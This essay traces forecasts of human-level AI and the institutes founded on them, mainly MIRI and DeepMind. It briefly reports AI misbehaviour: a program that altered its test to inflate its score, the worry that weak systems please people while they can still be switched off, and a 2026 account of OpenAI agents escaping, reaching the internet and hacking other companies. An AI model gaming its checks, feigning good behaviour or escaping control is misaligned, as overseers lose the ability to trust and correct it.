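# The forecast of human-level AI and the research institutes founded on it

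## What the forecast claims and how it becomes a reason to found an institute

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do virtually every intellectual task about as well as people can. Companies mostly use a looser term for the same idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers have forecast such machines since the early decades of the field. Since 2000, people who believed the forecast have founded and funded organisations because of it, including the Singularity Institute (2000), DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). Some of the founders wanted to prepare for the machines, others wanted to build them first and more safely, and several wanted both.

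To justify opening an institute, the founders needed more than a forecast; they also needed a view of exactly what was coming and when, and an argument that existing organisations would not deal with it in time.

### Definitions

OpenAI's launch announcement (2015) described AI that would reach "human performance on virtually every intellectual task" and gave no date. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more exact test to a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters who answer regular questionnaires. It defines AGI by the performance of professionals in 2025 and sets a maximum price.

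| Definition | Which tasks | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtually every intellectual task | Human performance | Not mentioned |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, physical work included | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | At most five times the cost of human labour |

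Suppose that in 2035 a company has a system that matches an ordinary professional at nearly all desk work, but costs twenty times as much as an employee and cannot lay bricks. OpenAI's founders could say that human-level AI had arrived. The system would not pass the panel's test until it got better and cheaper, perhaps in 2040, and HLMI would not arrive until robots could do jobs such as bricklaying, perhaps in 2055. Three people who expect this same course of events could therefore name three different years because they are using different definitions.

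In a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser showed how many choices go into defining human-level AI. His own version of HLMI covered 95% of occupations, allowed the machine six months of training and let it cost up to 10,000 times as much as a median worker. He noted that someone worried about jobs would want a test at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might look only at a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security. The term "human-level" is misleading because, as he also pointed out, a machine that has just reached human level in the last occupation required will probably be far above it in many of the others.

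Differences in definition do not fully explain why forecasts disagree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The phrasing of a question can also change the answer by decades. In the survey they cite, the median date for HLMI was 2047, but the median for "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but both survey questions asked what was feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted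 it. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents are not firmly committed to these dates.

### Possible, eventual, soon

People who say that human-level AI is coming may mean that it is possible, that someone will build it eventually, or that someone will build it soon. These claims rest on different evidence, and only the last makes founding an institute urgent.

The usual argument that human-level AI is possible starts from the brain, and the philosopher David Chalmers gives it in three steps in *The Singularity* (2010). First, the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, like those of any other organ. Second, people will in time be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Third, an emulation that behaved as a human brain does would be AI. The argument aims to show only that at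 least one route to AI exists, and engineers may well take another.

Critics have attacked each step of the argument. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose held that human thought goes beyond anything a computer program can do. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, and that if the brain uses some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers can in principle use it too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect emulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. After these replies, anyone who wants to deny outright that human-level AI is possible probably has to defend the view that something non-mechanical happens in the brain.

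Chalmers argues that AI is possible and that it will eventually arrive "absent defeaters", meaning a loss of interest, deliberate prevention, or a disaster such as nuclear war. With that proviso he expects AI "before long", which he defines as within centuries. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom writes that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. None of this supports the claim that AI will arrive soon. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

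The belief that the date matters so much owes much to the statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

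Chalmers divides the reasoning into three premises that can be accepted or rejected separately: there will be AI as intelligent as people; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's argument is meant to support the last premise, but it gives a reason to think only that each generation will improve on the one before, not that the improvements will stay large. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty points.

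An intelligence explosion requires gains that don't shrink from one generation to the next, or generations that arrive faster and faster. Chalmers gives an example with both, in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and works twice as fast. If the first redesign takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that takes six months, so an infinite number of generations fits into four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

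*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The same forecast has since motivated both efforts to build it and calls for caution.

### Timelines as probabilities

Good also gave a rough date, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The century ended without such a machine, but he was right to state his forecast as a probability. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a spread of probability over years, and a single year only summarizes that spread.

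The two common summaries of a forecast are the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, and the mode, the single most likely year. They can be far apart. For example, a forecaster might think that human-level AI has an 8% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The most likely year is then the next one, at 8%, because the chance falls to 7.4% for the year after and 6.8% for the one after that. But the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until the ninth year. Readers who hear "most likely next year" and readers who hear "about nine years" will think they are hearing different forecasts.

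A summary can also hide a condition. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, experts put it at 25% likely by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The headline year of 2050 leaves out the one chance in five that it does not happen this century at all. With that included, the figures come to roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the true median moves to the later 2050s. (The multiplication is only approximate, since each figure is a median of many people's answers.)

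Forecasters who are honest about their uncertainty tend to give wide ranges. Muehlhauser concluded in 2016 that people knew very little about when HLMI would arrive, and his own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years away.

### Why start before the machines exist

On Slate Star Codex in 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander summarized the case for early work in five claims: (1) people will eventually build human-level AI; (2) progress will continue past that level; (3) human survival will then depend on whether the AI's goals agree with ours; (4) useful research on this is possible now; and (5) it would therefore be unwise to put that research off until the need is obvious. He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three claims and about 50% confident in each of the last two, on which the case for founding an institute depends.

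To illustrate the timing argument, suppose that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 40 years and that the safety research takes 10 years. A team that starts now finishes in year 10 and has a 25% chance of being late, because AI arrives first in 10 of the 40 cases. A team that starts in 10 years finishes in year 20, the median arrival date, and has a 50% chance of being late. Someone who reasons that AI is 20 years away and the research takes 10, so there are 10 years to spare, is accepting that 50% risk.

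The one real advantage of waiting is that later researchers will know more about the machines and may work faster. But in this example, if waiting ten years cut the research from ten years to five, the chance of being late would still be 37.5%. To bring it back to 25%, the wait would have to cut the research time to zero.

Alexander thought that arrival might also be sudden. A human-level machine that could read everything, forget nothing and run a hundred times faster than a person would already be well past human level. If it could also improve its own algorithms, it might go from about as good as us to far better in days or months. Researchers who planned to study the first human-level systems at leisure would then have no time. He added a worry from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that good behaviour in a weak system may be poor evidence about a strong one, because a system that people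 can still switch off does best by pleasing them.

These arguments support doing research, but they don't show that it needs a new organisation. Founders justified new organisations by pointing to incentives. A firm that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. OpenAI therefore presented itself as a non-profit that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. As for universities, Chalmers observed in 2010 that the discussion since Good had taken place largely outside academic circles, and he suspected that its speculative flavour put academics off. Still, universities could house such work once somebody wanted to do it and found the money, which weakens the case for going elsewhere. Chalmers himself mentions Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later founded a centre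 for AI safety at Berkeley.

Founders who plan to build human-level AI themselves need a further premise, because a new competitor may make it arrive sooner. If their entry shortens the 40 years in the example to 30, a team that starts ten years of safety research today has a one-in-three chance of finishing too late. The founders would have to cut the research to seven and a half years, perhaps by studying real systems, just to offset the effect of their own entry.

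### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known objection in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He pointed to machine translation systems, which had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that nobody knew which ones.

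He repeated the comparison often. Fortune (2016) reported that at a conference the next year, he said he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng went further and complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to spend resources on a phantom when they should be thinking about lost jobs.

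Ng claimed that the problem is far away and that nobody can work on it usefully yet. Russell replied to the first claim in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger comes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to begin work. He also thought the Mars comparison was a poor one, because companies are spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody is shipping billions of people to Mars. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

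The asteroid comparison does not answer Ng's other claim, because engineers know what an asteroid is and roughly what would deflect it. If early researchers can learn nothing about the eventual machines, then the ten years of useful work in the example cannot begin until those machines take shape. A team that starts today would finish no sooner than one that waits, and would spend more money. Alexander's readers joked that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box.

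Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex that some problems affect very broad classes of machine, so people can study them without knowing how a future machine will be designed. Any system that learns by pursuing a reward may find a way to obtain the reward without doing the task. He recalled a program, bred to score well on a test, that altered the test to give itself an absurdly high score. Any system that takes orders may follow the words and miss the intention. Alexander was betting on what future machines would have in common, and he has proved right about rewards, at least, since developers now train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method he had in mind. He also bet on mathematical decision theory and puzzles such as Pascal's Wager, whose connection to present systems is much harder to see.

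Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2017 that there would be no clear sign that human-level AI was near. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on an experiment in which smoke fills a room. Students sitting alone responded 75% of the time, while students in groups tended to look at one another and stay put. Yudkowsky thinks the groups were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm works, he argues, because it makes leaving respectable, and AI has no equivalent. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that people who wait for one will, at best, act too late to help much. This is a good argument against waiting for consensus, but it is not evidence that the danger exists, and someone could use it to justify early action on almost any feared event.

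### Whether it has already arrived

In February 2026, eleven years after Ng spoke of hundreds of years, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that human-level AI already existed. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they asked for the kind of evidence that people accept from one another, at three rising levels: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. In their view, large language models had passed the first two levels, and few humans ever reach the third. They denied that general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking. In reply to the objections that models make things up and have no bodies, they argued that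 people have false memories and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his being able to move.

Critics answered in two ways. Some held that the right outputs are not enough to show intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also in *Nature*, argued that people infer intelligence in one another because they have no other explanation of the behaviour, whereas a language model's behaviour can be explained as statistical prediction of the next piece of text. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin noted that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without intelligence. Maudlin's point is logically sound, but Vannacci's standard seems too strong, since a complete neuroscience would also explain human behaviour by a known mechanism, and nobody would conclude from it that people are not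 intelligent.

Others doubted the performance itself. Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and his co-authors had replaced the original meaning of AGI, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, with good scores on tests that developers can train for. They cited a comparison in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but the models stayed confident when thin evidence made people hesitate. Reports that models had solved isolated open problems in mathematics did not change their minds, because they attributed the proofs mainly to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques.

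Maudlin's and Vannacci's objections matter little for a forecast, because OpenAI's definition, HLMI and the panel's test all concern what machines can do. But the forecast depends heavily on which of those definitions is used. Chen and his co-authors began from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", close to OpenAI's 2015 wording. About three months after they declared that such systems existed, the panel's median expert gave 2050 as the date for a machine that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation at no more than five times the cost.

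## The Singularity Institute, 2000, and the aim of building AI by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how to build a machine more intelligent than any person. Yudkowsky, who was twenty when he wrote it in January 2000, set 2010 as the target date but said that 2005 would be better. He defined "the Singularity" as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and proposed a new non-profit, the Singularity Institute, to help bring it about. The institute opened in July 2000. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and campaigns to stop anyone from building such a machine.

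### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky called 2010 the probable deadline for finishing AI ahead of more destructive technologies. It was not an estimate of how long AI would take, and he said it was "not the most likely date". He was most afraid of nanotechnology in the strong sense that the engineer Eric Drexler had made popular, meaning machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. He expected powerful organisations to turn it into weapons as fast as they could, then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought most people would probably die, and perhaps everyone. He believed that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the steps from invention to catastrophe.

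In an appendix, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and "uploading", copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started from expert guesses, including Drexler's date of 2015. He reached a median of 2012, with a 65% chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him that the median might be 2010 or earlier.

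On those figures, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI unless somebody sped AI up. Even if a project finished AI in 2010, nanotechnology would still come first about half the time, so Yudkowsky preferred 2005. He thought a determined effort could gain the ten or fifteen years, because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate. Bringing uploading forward by thirty years seemed basically impossible to him. He did not explain where his dates for AI and uploading came from.

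The deadline gave people a reason to try to build AI by 2010, but it wasn't evidence that they could succeed. Yudkowsky's rule was to judge an action by how much it changes the probabilities of good and bad futures. He imagined one course of action with a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, and another with chances of 20% and 45%. If the war would be as bad as the Singularity would be good, the second course is better, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. By the same rule, trying to build AI by 2010 could be worthwhile even if success was unlikely, as long as the attempt made humanity's destruction less likely. This answers the complaint that 2010 was too optimistic, but it makes the argument depend on the forecast of war.

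Yudkowsky soon began to treat the 2010 deadline as a forecast. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by Ben Garfinkel, collects examples of his failed predictions, which Garfinkel called cherry-picked. One, from about 2001, was that Yudkowsky's team had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is reasonable, since he started publishing in his teens, but he and his co-founders also opened an institute based on these views.

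### The seed AI

Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. The improved program uses its added intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it is far beyond human ability. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that Good's machine starts out more intelligent than its programmers. A seed AI is easier to write because it can start out weaker, but the theory is harder to believe, because the program has to keep finding improvements that lead to further improvements, all the way up to human level.

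Yudkowsky thought the program should start with computer code. The human brain has a region for vision but none for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI with a built-in sense for code might program better than people while it was still poor at everything else. It would begin as a debugging tool, and Yudkowsky hoped the savings in software costs would create an industry around it. A later step was a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) that could optimise itself.

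His best evidence was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original ideas in game-playing and chip design. In a 1998 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, a critic pointed out that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from it. Lenat thought that researchers had already found most of the big insights, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. He replied to the critic that Lenat was wrong, and that Cyc, Lenat's project to collect such knowledge, had failed in all its major goals. But Cyc's failure does not show that Eurisko could have kept improving. Researchers had seen so many self-improving programs make early gains and then stall that some of them called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

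In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers around the world to develop the core of a seed AI as open-source software. In a note added after the institute opened, he declared much of this plan obsolete and wrote that a private team would design the seed AI in three stages. He now thought he understood the design better and that it might take fewer resources than he had supposed.

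He had also lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. In an email about what was in store for 2008, Yudkowsky reasoned that because brain cells work at only about 200 cycles a second, even a spreadsheet run at that speed would need a massive number of processors working in parallel. The brain's parallel power may therefore overstate how much computing power a fast chip would need. The argument is plausible, but it concerns only hardware, and the team still had to write the program. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as a complex system of specialised processes on five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), which would be a lot for a small team to design.

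### Why he wanted a non-profit

Yudkowsky's reasons for an institute were mostly practical. The work would go faster if people did it full-time, and sympathisers needed somewhere to donate, preferably with a tax deduction. A non-profit could also apply to foundations for grants. The largest expense would come at the end, when the team ran the finished program on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky had once hoped to get the computing power for free. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined the institute asking to use all the planet's spare computer time for a day, then announcing in July 2007 that it was testing an AI. By January 2000 he had dropped the idea of running the program across the internet, because it would be an easy target for protesters and regulators.

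He guessed that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. The money would support two programmers, including himself. He expected most of the long-term funding to come from Silicon Valley millionaires, and this forecast was more accurate than the one about nanotechnology. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki, the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign in the winter of 2005–06 that matched donations up to $100,000.

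These reasons explain why someone who already wants to build a seed AI would set up a charity, but they do not show that universities or companies were unable to do the work. For that, Yudkowsky relied on his low opinion of the AI field. He believed its leading ideas dated from decades when researchers had small projects and weak computers, and so adopted theories of the mind that promised success with very few resources.

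Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the same wiki, its tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to a 2001 notice published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, the Singularity Institute would design, develop and teach the seed AI that became the first AI beyond human level. The institute did not aim to slow AI down. Yudkowsky had advised supporters to oppose or evade attempts to regulate AI, and he thought the project might have to move to Australia or China.

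### From building AI to making it safe

The founders assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral, as MIRI (2024) acknowledged in an account of its changes of strategy. If that were true, it would be best to build the most intelligent machine possible and let it decide what came next, so they thought caution was unnecessary. The deadline was another reason against caution. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, so he wrote that people could not be picky about what kind of Singularity they got.

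Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, took a first step away from this by treating benevolence as something designers have to build in. He analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's, and which differences designers could control. According to MIRI, he concluded as he worked on the problem that he had been "completely wrong" about intelligence and morality. Intelligence helps a machine reach its goals but does not guarantee that those goals are good, and a more intelligent machine with bad goals is more dangerous. MIRI dates its turn to this problem, now called alignment, to around 2003. In the same year it cancelled Flare, a programming language it had started developing for the seed AI.

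The institute still meant to build AI itself, only more carefully. Wei Dai revisited the old dispute over this plan in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), arguing that a small team working quickly and in secret could not have trusted its own checks. Even in cryptography, where research communities examine published security proofs, experts have found years later that a proof depended on a false assumption. One commenter replied that somebody will build the AI anyway, and that a large public project would probably do worse than MIRI would have done in 2010. This is the original deadline argument with rival AI projects in place of nanotechnology, and its weakness is that each rival can make the same argument about the others.

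The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) appeared after the target year had passed. The mission was now to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The plan gives no arrival date, and estimating the prospects for AGI had become a task for researchers. The institute also ran an annual conference for about 1,000 people and the website LessWrong, which had become a source of money and recruits. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to the mathematical foundations of alignment.

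### From research to calling for a halt

According to MIRI's own history, its leaders looked at the funding and progress of AI projects in 2017 and again grew more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They started a new research programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the institute's director, wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In the comments on a later appeal for funds, an employee called a research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had also produced essentially nothing.

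The previous section's case for starting early assumed that early research would be useful. MIRI started about two decades before ChatGPT, and its leaders concluded that neither they nor anyone else was likely to solve alignment in time. Their conclusion might mean that the problem is extremely hard, or that Andrew Ng was right and nobody could do much before the real machines existed. It might also mean very little. A reader of MIRI's 2024 account objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that others would fail.

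Two developments in 2023 turned MIRI towards politics. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than those staff had expected. MIRI made its first aim an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky, who had once planned to evade regulation, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. One staff member disagreed with the institute's new direction, arguing in a footnote to the 2024 account that its real advantage was in research, and that technical work on safety standards would persuade officials better than philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

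In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher expected it to take 52. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states less precisely that the institute would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were two decades away.

### Where it stands in 2026

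MIRI now mainly campaigns publicly and researches how governments could enforce a halt to dangerous AI advances. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and $8 million in 2026, some eighty times the yearly budget Yudkowsky sketched in 2000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains draft terms for halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. In June 2026 MIRI announced a news service, AI StopWatch. MIRI's autumn publications include a memo that collects statements by Chinese officials as evidence that China is willing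 to discuss AI governance.

The events of 2026 have helped the campaign. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how AI agents at OpenAI got loose within the company in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents support the institute's long-standing claim that capable systems may act against their developers' wishes. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since people noticed the agents and survived.

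*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, has not paid into his retirement account for ten years and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. If the danger he has in mind is AI, he must think it at least as likely that superhuman AI will arrive within that time, since it would have to arrive before it could cause the disaster. A quarter of a century earlier, in his email about 2008, Yudkowsky joked that it was ludicrous to imagine ever collecting Social Security.

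### Which premises failed

Yudkowsky's forecast of nanotechnology failed badly. His first estimate left at most a 5% chance that it would arrive after 2020, and by late 2026 nobody had built it. This removed the reason for choosing 2010 and the reason for accepting whatever kind of Singularity came first. His date for AI at the then-current pace, 2020, looks much better. It was only a few years too early if Chen and his co-authors are right that human-level AI existed by February 2026, and about thirty years too early if the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is right. He never explained how he reached that date, so it is hard to give him much credit either way.

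Nobody wrote a seed AI by hand. Developers train today's systems on large amounts of data, and their abilities emerge from the training. MIRI now describes such systems as "grown, not crafted". This change undermined the institute's safety work as well as its original plan, because that work had begun by asking which design features would make a mind friendly, and developers do not design a trained system's mind part by part. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 appeal wrote that Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, was the more likely route as late as 2015 or 2016, and complained of finding no explanation of when or why he changed his mind.

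Yudkowsky was right about programming, however. In 2000 he predicted that AI would first prove its commercial worth by cutting the cost of software, and in 2025 AI agents began to automate programming tasks that take people hours. The idea that AI could improve AI also remains plausible, since trained systems can help write and test their successors. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) covers whether one project could then race ahead of all the others. The economist Robin Hanson expected improvements to spread across many projects, while Yudkowsky expected one project to leap ahead suddenly.

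The claim that intelligence does not bring morality with it does not depend on when AI arrives. MIRI's call for a halt does depend on timing, though less precisely than the original plan did. The argument for it changes little whether superhuman AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, provided that alignment research would take longer still. If the research needed ten years and the machines were forty years away, the case for funding the research would be strong, but the case for an immediate worldwide ban would be much weaker.

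## DeepMind, 2010, and the argument from computing power

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build human-level AI, and sold it to Google in 2014. When they started, Legg had been predicting for about ten years that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. He got the date by extrapolating the growth of computing power, as several people had done in the 1990s. Legg's date, unlike Yudkowsky's, rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

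### How much computing a brain does

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) gave the best-known estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each check, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large. If the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

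Moravec compared this figure with the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialised chips provided about one-thirtieth as much. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain could apply only a thirtieth of its power to a problem as strange as chess. This is weak support for the figure, because he had no independent way to measure that fraction.

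In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) calculated a higher figure from the number of connections between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second. At five bits a signal, that comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise.

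In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed about 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If that is rounded to 10¹² and speed doubles every 18 months, reaching 10¹⁴ takes between six and seven doublings, or about 10 years, and reaching 10¹⁷ takes between sixteen and seventeen, or about 25 years. Supercomputers would therefore match the brain between 2007 and 2022. Bostrom also tried a doubling time of 12 months, and his published ranges were 2004 to 2008 for 10¹⁴ and 2015 to 2024 for 10¹⁷.

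The date depends surprisingly little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom's figure is a thousand times Moravec's, but that is only ten doublings, or 15 years. The date depends much more on whether the doubling continues, and Bostrom did not trust the trend to last more than about 15 years.

Moravec thought the price of hardware mattered more than the speed of the best machine. Nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person, he wrote, when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". So he asked when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000. Personal computers in 1997 had about a millionth of the power required. Closing that gap would take twenty doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each, so his answer was the 2020s. According to Grace (2015) of AI Impacts, by 2009 he thought costs were falling more slowly and expected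 to wait another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made curves like these famous. He claimed that computing power grows faster than exponentially, meaning the doubling time keeps shrinking. Moravec's history of the industry fits this claim, with a doubling time that fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

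### The missing algorithm

In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Bostrom noted in a postscript to his paper that the machine had passed Moravec's estimate, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and it had no general intelligence either, because that also requires the right program.

Moravec and Bostrom used hardware mainly to explain why AI had disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s. As computers got cheaper, research budgets shrank just as fast. AI researchers who had used ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s were using ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. So for decades their machines ran at about a million instructions a second, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. If he was right, the old failures are weak evidence of what researchers could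 do with a machine as powerful as a human brain, though better hardware alone would not guarantee success.

The argument from computing power relied on learning to get from hardware to intelligence. Moravec pointed to programs that read printed text. Programmers wrote rules by hand for recognising parts of letters when computers were slow. Once computers were about ten times faster, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Moravec thought the brain must also learn most of what it knows, because the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons.

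Bostrom added evidence from biology. When researchers redirected the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the hearing part of the brain, that part learned to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age can use the visual part of the brain to read Braille. If one general method of learning can handle sight, sound and touch, programmers can build intelligence from a suitable network, a rule for adjusting it, and plenty of data and computing power, instead of designing it piece by piece as Yudkowsky had planned to do in his seed AI.

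This makes the missing algorithm look easier to find, but it doesn't show when researchers will find it. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning rules in about fifteen years, by 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, then the usual way to train artificial neural networks, would work well for more than a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest language models. He was right that learning would matter most but wrong about backpropagation, and he could hardly have dated a breakthrough he did not expect. In 2008 he clarified that he had only been outlining a case and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

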